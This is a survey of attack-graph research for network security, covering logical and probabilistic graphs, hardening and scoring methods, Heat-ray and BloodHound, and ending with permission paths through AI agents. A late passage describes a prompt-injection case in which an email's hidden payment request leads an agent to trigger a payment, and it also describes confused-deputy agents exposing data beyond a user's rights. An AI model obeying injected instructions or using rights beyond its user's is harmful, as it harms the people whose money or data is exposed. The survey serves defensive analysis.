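The 2005 tool could list what an attacker might obtain and print separate attack paths, but it did not draw a complete graph. In 2006, Ou, Boyer and McQueen recorded each successful use of a rule to build a complete *logical attack graph*, which has one node for each fact and one for each use of a rule. A rule can be used only when all its conditions are true, and a fact is true if at least one rule supports it.

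In their version of the example, fact 5 has two supports. The attacker can change files by controlling the file server, or directly from the web server if the file server's sharing settings are too permissive. Repairing the flaw in the file server would remove fact 4, but fact 5 and everything that follows from it would still hold. The graph shows both supports, whereas a single attack path would show only one.

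The graph stays fairly small because each rule involves at most two machines that can vary. With N machines, there are at most N² ways to choose them for a given rule, so the number of rule uses and the size of the graph grow at most with the square of N.

The researchers tested this on simulated networks in which every machine had the same flaws. In the hardest case, where every machine could connect to every other, they generated complete attack graphs for up to 1,000 machines on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory, although the largest graphs almost filled the memory. For N machines, the running time grew between N² and N³, so doubling the number of machines multiplied the time by between four and eight. They attributed the growth beyond N² to slow node lookups and expected a faster lookup method to bring it close to N².

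The size of the graph also depends on the network's layout. When all machines connected only through one central machine, adding more machines did not change the number of derived facts in the graph, because there was still only one route to the target.

They also compared their tool with Sheyner's on networks with five flaws per machine. Sheyner's tool was slower partly because it ran on an older processor with a quarter of the memory. But its running time also grew exponentially, which the hardware does not explain.

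### Working out who can connect to whom

The rule for moving between machines requires a list of allowed connections, which can take a lot of work to produce. Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, addressed this problem in NetSPA, a tool from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A straightforward method is to build a table with a row for every machine and a column for every *port* (a numbered entry point through which a program accepts connections) on every machine, and record in each cell whether the network allows that connection. With 1,000 machines and 20 ports on each, the table has 20 million cells, and filling in each one may require checking every firewall rule.

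NetSPA avoids most of this work in two ways. It groups machines that the firewalls treat identically, so that one calculation serves the whole group. It also leaves a row empty until the attacker controls a machine in that row, since nobody needs to know where an uncompromised machine could connect. With two groups of 200 machines and one port each, the full table has 160,000 cells, but grouping could reduce that to as few as 800. The researchers found that grouping cut computation and memory about a hundredfold in many networks. It helps least when firewalls have a separate rule for every machine, which they did not expect in practice. Grouping could help less with agents if each had its own permissions, which least privilege encourages.

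NetSPA ignores the attacker's skill and motives. It assumes that attackers will exploit any flaw they can reach, so in this respect it resembles a reachable set built from permissions alone. Lippmann and colleagues adopted this assumption because details about individual flaws were often missing or inconsistent, and because attackers seemed to need little skill. They cite an analysis that rated about 70% of the flaws announced in the first half of 2004 as easy to exploit. When somebody wrote code to exploit a flaw, it appeared on average six days after the announcement. If a firewall allows a connection only at certain hours, NetSPA by default makes the similarly pessimistic assumption that the connection is always open, because an attacker can wait.

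The researchers tried NetSPA on three working networks, the largest with 3,400 machines, and on simulated networks of more than 40,000. On the working networks, it identified a few machines that outsiders would need as stepping stones, so administrators could repair those first. System administrators wanted to enter little data by hand and to run the analysis on their own premises, preferably on a computer with no network connection, because a finished attack graph would show an attacker how to break in. The same concern would apply to a published map of everything an AI agent could reach.

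In 2006, Ingols and colleagues at the laboratory introduced the *multiple-prerequisite graph*, which gives shared conditions their own nodes. *Generating a Multiple-Prerequisite Attack Graph*, a patent document, describes the pattern. A node for access to a machine leads to a node for a prerequisite, such as being able to connect to a group of ports, which leads to nodes for the flaws it exposes. If 100 machines can all connect to the same 100 flawed ports, a graph with direct links needs 10,000 edges, while one with a shared prerequisite node needs 200.

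On typical networks, these graphs grow almost in proportion to the size of the network. The prototype processed simulated networks of more than 50,000 machines in under four minutes. On a working network of more than 250 machines, it helped uncover a previously unknown configuration error. The simulations show that the method can handle a large organisation, but the smaller trial is better evidence that the results are useful.

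### Smaller graphs and larger computers

Researchers kept trying to reduce the size of attack graphs, partly because many ways of analysing a finished graph take much longer as it grows. Mell and Harang (2015) found that in the most widely used format, the number of nodes could grow with the square of the number of machines, when linear growth would be enough. A format from 2002 had already achieved linear growth in nodes, but it could produce enormous numbers of unnecessary edges, and later researchers made little use of it. Mell and Harang combined the two formats. On a model of a working network with 5,968 nodes, their format needed 94% fewer nodes and 64% fewer edges than the most widely used one.

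Other researchers kept the detailed state graphs and used more computing power. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, divided the work among the computers in a research cluster. Their example network had 150 computers, a fifth of which had an exploitable flaw. The state graph contained 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges and took up 13.5 gigabytes. Two computers in the cluster, each running 40 parallel tasks, generated it in about 137 seconds.

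This is far beyond what Sheyner's tool could do, but the growth problem remains. Only about 30 machines in the network had a flaw, yet they produced almost 57 million edges. Adding more computers to the cluster increased the total time, because one computer had to collect the partial graphs and remove the duplicates, which already took about half of the 137 seconds. Li and Hale suggest several ways to speed up the merging, and note that some uses do not require a merged graph. For now, the main benefit of a cluster is that it has enough memory to hold the graph. A state graph is therefore still an option for a small deployment in which the order of events matters, but not for an organisation with thousands of flawed machines.

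### What compact graphs leave out

A small attack graph can contain an enormous number of paths. If an attack has 20 stages with two alternatives at each, the graph needs only a few dozen nodes but contains 2²⁰ paths, more than a million. When Ou, Boyer and McQueen used the earlier version of MulVAL to print every path separately, it failed on a real network of 20 machines. A tool can quickly establish whether an outcome is reachable and which facts support it, but may be unable to list every way to reach it. Attack paths are hard to count for the same reason, and the monitoring study by Ortalo and colleagues had already found such counts to be a poor guide to security.

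Some of the connections in a logical attack graph are also useless. An attacker who controls a machine can change its files, and changing its files can give control of the machine, so each fact appears to support the other. MulVAL avoids repeating this reasoning endlessly, but the loop can remain in the graph. Ou and colleagues described a method for removing such loops but left implementing it to future work.

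The monotonicity assumption causes a different kind of error, because some steps destroy access. Phillips and Swiler describe an attacker who knocks a user's computer offline in order to take over its connection to another machine. In a monotonic analysis, the attacker can still use the disabled computer afterwards, so the analysis may include routes that the attacker's own actions have closed. The analysis can also combine outcomes that exclude each other. If an agent can afford either of two purchases but not both, a monotonic analysis marks both as reachable and doesn't record that making one rules out the other.

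For defenders this is usually the safer mistake, since it adds routes instead of hiding them. Ou, Boyer and McQueen argued that it seldom matters for networks, because almost every attack stems from a faulty setting, and a rule can link that setting to the result without describing the events in between. For instance, the attack on the user's connection could become a single rule that an attacker who can listen in on a connection may be able to take it over. They had not encountered an attack for which this failed. The argument is less convincing when the loss of access is the harm. Sheyner and colleagues wanted to check whether a legitimate user can always get to a server despite an intruder, and noted that a simple search for reachable states cannot determine this. Model checking can, although they had not yet added it to their tool.

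A rule-based method from 2005 treats each attack as a rule for changing the system, without assuming that attackers never lose privileges. When the rules do not interfere with one another, the method can use fast algorithms. For other rule sets, it uses a series of shortcuts that its developers say are efficient in most practical cases. The method can represent more than a monotonic analysis and handles larger networks than model checking, but it is not guaranteed to be fast in the worst case.

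An attack graph can only be as complete as the scan data behind it. This limit applies even to Topological Vulnerability Analysis, a tool that uses the algorithm of Ammann and colleagues and that a book chapter on InformIT describes as giving a "complete map" of all possible paths into a network. When Lippmann and colleagues checked one part of their own network, their scanner reported the software version for only about 30% of open ports. Versions were also an unreliable guide to flaws, because a repair often left the version number unchanged, so they relied on the scanner's direct tests for flaws instead. Administrators still had to describe by hand how the parts of the network connected.

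MulVAL's rules also had gaps. In January 2005, they covered 169 of the 202 flaws (84%) in the public list for Red Hat Linux. They handled flaws that let attackers gain privileges or shut down a service, but not those that only leaked or corrupted data, because the flaw database did not specify which data was at risk. An analysis of agents would need that detail, since the build-log agent does its damage without anyone gaining a privilege.

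Collecting the data also took much longer than analysing it. Scanning one ordinary Linux machine took 236 seconds, about 15 times as long as analysing 2,000 machines. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel ran their scanner on 33 computers around the world at the same time, and four had not reported when the researchers ended the test after 15 minutes. If an analyst ran the analysis without those four reports, MulVAL would treat the missing machines as if they had no flaws.

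## Turning a graph into a score, 2003 to today

An administrator with an attack graph still has to decide what to fix first, and whether the network is any safer afterwards. Researchers have therefore proposed many ways to reduce a graph to a number or a short list of changes. Janse van Rensburg (2018), in *Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, collects many of them. These are the main ones:

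| Summary | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of machines an attacker can reach | How much could we lose? | How hard each machine is to reach |
| Shortest route | How few steps does an attacker need? | Other routes, and the difficulty of each step |
| Cheapest route | How little effort does an attacker need? | Other routes |
| Number of routes | How many ways in are there? | Difficulty, and how far the routes overlap |
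| Weakest adversary | What must an attacker have at the start? | The effort of the attack itself |
| Probability of reaching the goal | How likely is an attack to succeed? | The size of the loss |
| Smallest or cheapest blocking set | What should we change? | The benefit of making only some of the changes |

The first is closest to measuring an AI agent's reachable set. Lippmann and colleagues used it for networks, where an analyst can weight each machine by its importance.

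### The cheapest way to block an attack

*Network hardening* means changing a network so that an attacker can't reach the goal. In 2003, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues published a method for finding the cheapest way to do this. It searches for changes to the *initial conditions*, the facts that hold before the attack begins, such as which services are switched on. An administrator can switch off a service, but can't directly remove a privilege that the attacker gains during the attack.

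*An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (Wang, Islam and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example network. A file server and a database server sit behind a firewall, and an outside attacker wants full control of the database server. If a machine can transfer files to a server, an attacker on that machine can add that machine to the server's list of trusted machines and then log in without a password. The attacker can use this method on the database server directly, or use it to enter the file server first and then use it again from there. A flaw in SSH, the file server's remote login service, gives a second way into that server. Once on the database server, the attacker uses another flaw to gain full control.

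Suppose the administrator cannot repair that last flaw or change how trusted logins work. Four conditions remain:

- D: outsiders can transfer files to the database server.
- I: the file server can transfer files to the database server.
- F: outsiders can transfer files to the file server.
- S: outsiders can reach the flawed SSH service.

The attacker succeeds if

D or (I and (F or S)).

To make this false, the administrator must remove D, and must also remove either I or both F and S. That leaves two solutions, {D, I} and {D, F, S}. If every change is equally disruptive, the first is better because it requires fewer changes. If the database server depends on files from the file server, the second may be better. Removing S alone would not make the expression false, although a scanner might well put the SSH flaw at the top of its list.

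For the build-log agent, the expression is "read the log and post a comment". Removing either permission blocks the leak, but the agent needs both to do its job.

Wang and colleagues say their group's earlier work on hardening treats every protected resource as equally important and every attack as either impossible or trivial. An analyst can't use the method to tell which of two imperfect networks is better.

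### Adding up difficulty

In 2007, Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, gave each step a *resistance*, a number for the time and effort it takes. Resistances combine as they do in an electrical circuit. If the attacker needs both of two steps, the total is

r₁ + r₂.

If either step will do, it is

1 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂),

which is always lower than both r₁ and r₂. The second rule has the same form as the formula of Dacier and colleagues for the average effort before one of several available steps succeeds.

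The 2007 paper uses the same attack on the same two servers. It assigns a resistance of 10 to exploiting either software flaw, 2 to altering a list of trusted machines, and 1 to logging in afterwards. Entering the file server therefore has a resistance of 2 + 1 = 3 through the trusted list or 10 through the SSH flaw, and the two options have a combined resistance of about 2.3. Moving on to the database server adds 3, for a total of 5.3. The direct route to the database server has a resistance of 3, and combining it with the indirect route gives about 1.9. Exploiting the last flaw adds 10, so the network scores 11.9.

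Separately, the three routes score 13, 16 and 23. The network scores lower than any of them, as the researchers intended, because extra routes give the attacker more chances. But putting those three scores directly into the second formula would give about 5.5, which is too low. All three routes end with the same difficult step, and the formula would count it as three separate obstacles.

Wang and colleagues also let one step change the resistance of another, since an attacker who has altered one trusted list will find the next one easier to alter. The numbers are illustrative. When nobody can supply numbers, the paper offers the weakest-adversary comparison. If an attack on one network requires everything that an attack on another requires, plus something more, the first network is more secure. Many pairs of networks can't be ranked this way, because attacking each one requires something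 that attacking the other does not.

### From difficulty to probability

The 2008 paper replaces resistance with probability. Each step e has a probability p(e) that an attacker can and will take it once all its conditions hold. If the step needs both conditions c₁ and c₂, the overall probability that an attacker completes it is

P(e) = p(e) × P(c₁) × P(c₂).

If either of two steps produces condition c, then

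P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂).

The subtraction avoids double-counting an attacker who completes both steps. In the example network, the probability is 0.8 for altering a trusted list, 0.9 for logging in afterwards, and 0.1 for exploiting either flaw.

| The attacker | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| enters the file server by the trusted list | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| enters the file server either way | 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.72 × 0.1 | 0.748 |
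| goes on from there to the database server | 0.748 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| enters the database server either way | 0.72 + 0.54 − 0.72 × 0.54 | 0.87 |
| gains full control of it | 0.87 × 0.1 | 0.087 |

On this reading, about 9% of attackers would succeed. p(e) covers both what attackers can do and what they choose to do. A score of this kind for an AI agent would therefore combine capability with propensity, and an analyst would have to re-estimate it for each new model.

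A report from NIST, the US standards institute, presents probabilistic attack graphs as a way to measure the security risk of an organisation's whole network.

Both formulas assume that the steps are independent. Frigault and Wang relaxed this assumption, also in 2008, with *Bayesian attack graphs*. Each node has a table of its probability for every combination of the facts it depends on, so the model can represent cases where success at one step makes success at another more likely. Filling in these tables takes a lot of data, because a node that depends on ten yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Janse van Rensburg doubts that existing databases of flaws are suitable for this.

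### Shared steps, loops and the cost of exact answers

Multiplying probabilities goes wrong when two routes share a step. Nguyen (2018), in *An Approach to Incorporating Uncertainty in Network Security Analysis*, works out a case with a starting point, a target and two machines between them, a and b. The five links are start to a (p₁), a to target (p₂), a to b (p₃), start to b (p₄) and b to target (p₅). The exact probability that some route is open is

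p₁p₂ + p₄p₅ + p₁p₃p₅ − p₁p₂p₃p₅ − p₁p₂p₄p₅ − p₁p₃p₄p₅ + p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅.

If every link has an even chance of being open, this comes to 0.469. Applying the two simple formulas one node at a time gives 0.484, because they treat the arrivals from a and from b as independent even though both may depend on the first link. The error can be much larger. Suppose the first link has an even chance of being open, the link from start to b is missing and the others are certain. The attacker then succeeds with probability 0.5, but the simple formulas give 0.75.

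Repeated steps cause the opposite error. In the 2008 example, an attacker who goes through both servers uses the trusted-list trick twice, and the formulas give that route a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.52, before the final flaw. But an attacker who can use the trick once can very probably use it again, in which case the figure should be close to 0.72. Because the two errors are in opposite directions, the result is not a reliable upper or lower limit. The second error would probably matter for AI agents, because a model that has obeyed one hidden instruction seems more likely than average to obey the next.

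Loops are a further difficulty. Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Some loops can never start, because each step in them needs the other to happen first. Everything in such a loop has a probability of zero.
- Some have only one way in. The analyst can cut the link that leads back to the entrance, since it only gives attackers something they already have.
- Some have two ways in, and there is no good reason to cut one link instead of another.

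They handle the third kind by counting each attacker only the first time the attacker arrives. To score a node, the program deletes the links leading out of it, removes whatever has become unreachable, and calculates the probability from what remains. It has to repeat this for every node in the loop with more than one incoming link, because a score from one trimmed graph may be wrong in another. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, which Nguyen considers a serious limit on their use for attack graphs.

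Even without loops, exact answers soon take a lot of computation. A graph with m uncertain links has 2ᵐ possible versions, depending on which links are open. Nguyen's five links give 32, but 40 links would give more than a trillion. Computing the exact probability that a route exists is *#P-complete*, which means it is as hard as a large class of counting problems that have no known fast general method.

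Analysts can estimate the probability that the graph has an open route by generating random versions of it and calculating the share that have one. If the true probability is R, the variance of the estimate from k samples is R(1 − R)/k. For a probability of 0.087 and 10,000 samples, the error is typically about 0.003. Muñoz-González and colleagues developed another approximate method, for Bayesian attack graphs, that takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Janse van Rensburg judges its loss of accuracy to be small, especially compared with the uncertainty in the data.

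### Counting unknown flaws

Scores based on known flaws count a network with none as perfectly safe, even though it may have flaws nobody has discovered. Lists of known flaws are also incomplete. When Janse van Rensburg collected 26 vulnerabilities in smart-home and similar devices from databases, research papers and technical reports, 12 had no identifier in the standard public catalogue.

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, start from the assumption that nobody can say how likely an unknown flaw is. They count how many different ones an attacker would need. A *zero-day* flaw is one that defenders do not yet know about, and the score is

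k = the smallest number of distinct zero-day flaws on any route to the asset.

Their example has two machines behind a firewall. The first runs a website and an SSH service, the second runs only SSH, and the firewall blocks outside connections to the second. No service has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph contains no route to the second machine. The administrator can open SSH on the first machine to everyone or restrict it to a few listed addresses, but the graph shows no benefit from restricting it.

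Counting unknown flaws does give a reason to limit SSH connections to listed addresses. If anyone can connect, one SSH flaw is enough, because the attacker can use it on the first machine and again on the second. The score counts that flaw once, so k = 1. If only listed addresses can connect, an outsider must first find a flaw in the website or the address filter, or get past the firewall, and then use the SSH flaw, so k = 2.

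The score also shows when a defence is wasted. With the address list in place, running different SSH software on each machine, so that one flaw can't open both, would not raise k. The attacker could still get in with a flaw in the website and another in the second machine's SSH.

Finding the exact value of k is NP-hard and so can be very slow. Checking whether k reaches a fixed, small threshold is much easier, because the program only has to try combinations of fewer flaws than the threshold. The MulVAL test that added imaginary flaws to one or two programs at a time was such a check. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original method assumes a complete attack graph already exists.

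The count also gives every unknown flaw equal weight. A network that can be breached through one flaw in extremely well-tested software scores worse than one that requires two flaws in carelessly written software. Janse van Rensburg's rules for comparing networks would leave these two unranked, because the one-flaw attack may be nearly impossible and the two-flaw attack easy.

### Do the scores measure security?

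Those rules come from a test that needs no data on attacks. Janse van Rensburg builds pairs of attack graphs whose correct ranking is hard to dispute, then checks whether a score ranks them correctly. Taking the same steps in a different order should make no difference, adding a required step can't make an attack easier, and adding a route can't make it harder.

The number of routes fails this test. If a network has a single route and gains a required step in the middle that the attacker can perform in five ways, the attacker has more to do, so the network is at least as secure as before. But the number of routes rises from one to five, wrongly indicating that the network is less secure.

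The smallest number of links a defender must cut also fails as a score. Suppose one network allows the attacks a-b-c and a-b-d, and another allows b-a-c and d-b-a. The two networks' attacks use the same exploits in different orders, so the networks should score the same. But one cut is enough in the first network, where both attacks begin with the same links, while the second needs two because its attacks share no links. Counting the exploits a defender must disable fixes this, since disabling a alone stops every attack in both networks.

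This test can show that a score is wrong but not that it is right. It also assumes that the difficulty of a step doesn't depend on what the attacker has already done, an assumption the 2007 resistance paper rejects.

Few studies compare attack-graph scores with real intrusions. Janse van Rensburg cites a survey by Verendel of 90 papers on measuring security, most of which had no empirical evaluation. Idika, in *Characterizing and aggregating attack graph-based security metric*, a Purdue dissertation, found no earlier analysis of how attack-graph scores respond to security incidents. The Oxford thesis has no field test either, because serious attacks on any one system are rare and it is almost impossible to establish why a given system escaped. It cites a 2015 evaluation that found existing tools highly unreliable and inaccurate.

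Many probabilistic scores take their probabilities from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scheme for rating the severity of individual flaws, and the evidence on these inputs is mixed. According to the thesis, Allodi and Massacci found that repairing flaws in order of CVSS score was no better than picking them at random. But Wang and colleagues mention a study in which several measures based on CVSS correlated with how long a system took to compromise. A correlation for individual systems is encouraging, but it doesn't validate the arithmetic that combines many flaws into one score.

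Defenders of the scores reply that a number can help with a decision without being a true probability. The thesis attributes this view to Sanders, who holds that a metric can be useful without being completely correct, and Wang and colleagues say that k is meant to rank networks, not to quantify their security. The 2008 example partly supports them. By its formulas, repairing the SSH flaw would lower the attacker's chance of full control only from 0.0871 to 0.0865, while blocking outside file transfers to the database server would lower it to 0.054. The 0.1 for the final flaw is a guess, but it multiplies both results equally, so blocking the transfers lowers the chance more whatever the right value is.

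Other guesses could change the ranking, and an analyst can check for that. Making a link more likely to be open never lowers the attacker's chance of success, a property Nguyen uses to handle uncertain inputs. If the links are independent and the analyst knows only a range for each, calculating the result once with all the lowest values and once with all the highest gives its lower and upper limits. If one option's range of results lies entirely below another's, the ranking holds for every value in between.

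But the number of routes and the number of cuts can't be defended as ways to rank networks, because their rankings failed Janse van Rensburg's test. Herley and van Oorschot, whom the thesis also cites, set a stricter standard: anyone who makes a claim about security should specify what would prove it false. A ranking can meet that standard if it is used to predict which of two networks attackers will compromise more often, although checking the prediction would require years of records from many comparable networks.

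## From software flaws to permissions, 2009 to 2026

An attacker in the 2008 example could enter the database server through its list of trusted machines, which is a convenience rather than a software flaw. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) built an attack graph entirely from this kind of ordinary access. As in a privilege graph, a path can exist even when nothing is broken, but their graph covered a far larger organisation.

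They named the problem the *identity snowball attack*. When Alice logs in to a computer, her organisation's identity service gives that computer a ticket to act on her behalf, so she doesn't have to keep entering her password. An attacker who takes over the computer can use the ticket on every machine where Alice has administrative rights. Other people are logged in to those machines, and their tickets give the attacker access to still more, all while the identity service works as designed.

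The nodes of the graph are machines, accounts and security groups, which are lists of accounts that share the same rights. An edge means that whoever controls the first node can also control the second. There are four kinds:

- from a machine to an account that has logged in to it
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine it administers

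A path might run from Alice's desktop to her account, then to a project group, then to the project's test computer. If an administrator removes Alice from the group, an attacker on her desktop can no longer reach the test computer that way.

The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, used 8.5 days of records from March 2007 for one large, unnamed organisation. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 groups and about 4.5 million edges. Of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, 981 would each let an attacker reach more than 1,000 others.

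The researchers got that result by assuming people will keep logging in to the same machines, so an attacker only has to wait. They also tried the opposite assumption, in which no login recurs and each ticket disappears immediately. The median attacker could still take over more than 700 machines within a day.

### Asking the administrator

The obvious remedy is to remove edges, but many of them are needed. Alice may have to administer her own laptop, and nobody can check 4.5 million edges by hand to see which are dispensable. Heat-ray therefore works in rounds:

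1. An algorithm looks for a small set of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. It gives each edge e a benefit b(e), the number of shortest paths that cross it in a sample.
2. The program shows an administrator 900 proposals. Some are single edges and others are whole bundles, such as all the administrative rights of one group.
3. The administrator marks some proposals as acceptable and others as changes that would stop people from working.
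4. A learning algorithm estimates the cost c(e) of removing each edge. It looks for costs that satisfy b(e) − c(e) ≥ 1 for accepted edges and b(e) − c(e) ≤ −1 for rejected ones, and extends the pattern to all other edges using 12 simple features, such as how many accounts point to the node where the edge starts.

The next round uses the new costs. Dunagan and colleagues compared ten rounds with simpler rules that could make a similar number of proposals:

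| Changes made | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that still lead to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |
| Remove rights from groups with many members and many machines | about 500 |
| Let powerful accounts log in to only one machine | about 780 |
| Both of these rules | about 240 |

The simpler rules did worse because they use only the size of each group or account, not what it connects. Learning the costs also helped, mostly in later rounds. Without it, the number of dangerous starting machines averaged 2.6% higher in the first two rounds, when the worst edges were obvious, and 21.4% higher in the next six.

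Ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable under guidelines the researchers had worked out with the organisation's administrators. One guideline treats any account that logs in to more than ten machines as running an automatic script, so some of the accepted changes might have proved impractical. The 96% reduction, from 981 to 41, was also calculated on the graph, not measured by counting attacks prevented. But it shows that a few permissions can account for most of what an attacker could reach.

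Most earlier attack-graph methods started from a valuable target and searched for routes to it. Dunagan and colleagues instead counted how far an attacker could get from each starting point, because losing thousands of ordinary desktops would also be unacceptable. Their measure is therefore close to the size of a reachable set. An analyst could count what an AI agent can reach in the same way, without first deciding which outcome to worry about.

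### BloodHound

In 2016, Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound, a free program that draws this kind of graph, and presented it at DEF CON, a hacker convention. According to the abstract of their talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, people hired to test a network's security would collect credentials, see which new systems these opened, and repeat until they reached their goal. Only then could they see the whole route, which might not be the shortest. In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, Robbins quotes a remark by John Lambert of Microsoft, "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs," and reports that BloodHound finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks.

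BloodHound began with Active Directory, the Microsoft service that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions. Its nodes are users, computers, groups and other objects in the directory. Its edges are permissions and other relationships that an attacker could use, and they always point in the direction of access. The documentation from SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, gives this example:

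User → (MemberOf) → Group → (GenericAll) → Domain

The user belongs to the group, which has full control of the domain (a whole Windows network under one administration), so the user has full control too. An edge from the group to the user would be misleading, because a group has no power over its members.

An analyst finds paths by writing a query in Cypher, a language for searching graph databases. The query describes a pattern, such as any chain of edges from an ordinary user to the domain, and the database returns the matching chains. The usual target is *Tier Zero*, the most critical objects in the network. SpecterOps measures *exposure* by counting backwards from Tier Zero to get the number or percentage of identities with a path to it. It measures *impact* by counting forwards from a given asset, as Heat-ray does, to get the number or percentage of objects that an attacker could take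 over through that asset.

A *choke point* is an edge that many paths have to cross. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Adelaide, describes how BloodHound ranks these edges. The thesis relies on its maker's patent for BloodHound because the full method is not public. If an edge runs from u to v, and v can reach Tier Zero, the edge's score is the number of nodes that can reach u.

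Suppose 500 users belong to a group that can reset the passwords of two Tier Zero administrators. The right to reset each password scores about 500, but removing only one of these rights leaves all 500 users with a path through the other. Ranking single edges therefore has the same weakness as ranking single flaws or tools.

Ngo therefore treats the task as cutting every path with as little effort as possible. In one of the thesis's methods, the program shows an administrator a complete path, asks which edge to remove, and repeats this until no path is left. The program has to ask because permissions, unlike flaws, usually have a legitimate use. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that removing a permission may require an audit first.

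That paper also says that attackers and administrators both use these graphs, whereas many other attack-graph models are only of theoretical interest. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) calls BloodHound the most influential tool of its kind. Despite BloodHound's wide use, Ngo cites a 2025 survey in which about 70% of users still had at least one path to Tier Zero.

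### Whose identity an agent uses

In July 2026, SpecterOps extended BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version of BloodHound, to AI agents that run on Microsoft's services. Lagonsin (2026) reported the launch, along with support for Amazon's cloud, in *SpecterOps adds AWS & Entra Agent ID to BloodHound*. Entra is Microsoft's cloud identity service, and Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities within it. Shamir (2026), SpecterOps's head of research and development, gives the fullest account in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*.

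Shamir's main argument is that an agent often acts under a different identity from the person who calls it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the person who makes an agent can connect it to other services with their own credentials. When an employee with few rights asks the agent for something, the agent can then fetch it with the maker's rights. The employee is allowed to use the agent, and the maker needs the access for work and set up the connection deliberately. Together, these reasonable decisions give the employee a route to data that the employee could not open directly. If the agent is public, anyone with the link has the same route.

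The identity can change again at the next step. The agent may start an automated workflow in Power Automate, another Microsoft product, and that workflow may start a second one with its own stored connections. By then, the system that decides whether to allow the action may have no information about the employee.

Security researchers call an agent in this position a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer rights gets to use its own rights on their behalf. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the case formally. If R is the set of permitted pairs of identities and resources, then

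(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In its example, a user who has no access to the personnel database asks to see every employee's salary. The agent has access, and it answers the request.

The person with fewer rights may be someone other than the agent's user. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, since it can check who is calling but not whether the request came from an email.

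One remedy is to put the limits in the credential, so that they travel with the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers several such schemes, including VERA, which keeps a graph of who has delegated what to whom. When someone withdraws a grant, access to a shared agent continues as long as another independent chain of authorisation is still valid. An administrator who wants to end that access must find every chain, just as a defender must remove every support for a fact in a logical attack graph.

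A review of a single agent's settings can show who may use it, which connection it uses and what the connection's owner may do. Shamir objects that such a review generally can't combine these facts across several products, follow each change of identity, or identify what becomes reachable further on. Different teams may also review the two ends of the route and each find its own part acceptable. BloodHound's extension adds an edge from the agent to the identity it acts as, so a search can continue from there into the rest of the company's graph.

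### Independent evidence

Microsoft's documentation confirms the main mechanism, warning that an agent with its maker's credentials could let users see or do things that only the maker is allowed to. The option to use the maker's credentials is on by default, but administrators can turn it off so that the agent uses each user's credentials instead. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because nobody is there to sign in.

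Two other security companies have examined Entra's agent identities. Each agent identity belongs to a *blueprint*, a template that holds the credentials for every agent made from it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each organisation that uses it. Anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can act as all of them. Datadog defines the blueprint's *blast radius* as all the identities and privileges that a compromise of the blueprint would expose.

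Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports from practical tests that agents can inherit permissions through their blueprint. These permissions do not appear on the agent's own record, so a reviewer who checks only that record will underestimate the agent's access. The tester also tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity. Microsoft's restrictions blocked 97 and allowed 944, including some with much the same effect as the blocked ones.

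Another of these tests is relevant to the theory of the 1970s. It showed that the blueprint's local identity could always create new agent identities, even when neither the administration portal nor Microsoft's programming interface showed that permission. An analysis that assumes a fixed set of identities would therefore be wrong here.

These findings support Shamir's description of the risk but don't show how well BloodHound detects it. No independent test of the extension seems to have been published.

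The edge from an agent to its maker may also overstate what a user can reach. If the maker's credentials serve only one tool, and that tool only reads one list, the user can reach that list but not everything else the maker can open. The edge overstates the user's access by less if the user can edit the agent because, as Shamir notes, a co-author may be able to change the agent's tools while it continues to use someone else's credentials. A graph of identities therefore needs to record both which identity each tool uses and what the tool can do with it.

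### What the records leave out

Permission graphs are easier to build than graphs of software flaws because a system has to record permissions in order to enforce them. Lippmann and colleagues' scanner often could not identify software versions, whereas a directory can list every member of a group. Dunagan and colleagues also needed far less data from each machine than earlier tools that examined the permissions on every file, but they relied on three data-collection systems that had taken several person-years to build.

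The records can be out of date. A login edge may exist for only an hour, and Ngo found that defences chosen from a single snapshot of the graph worked poorly as the graph changed. Heat-ray avoids part of this problem by treating every login in its observation period as permanent. This may overstate the danger, but it does not omit a route that someone has already used.

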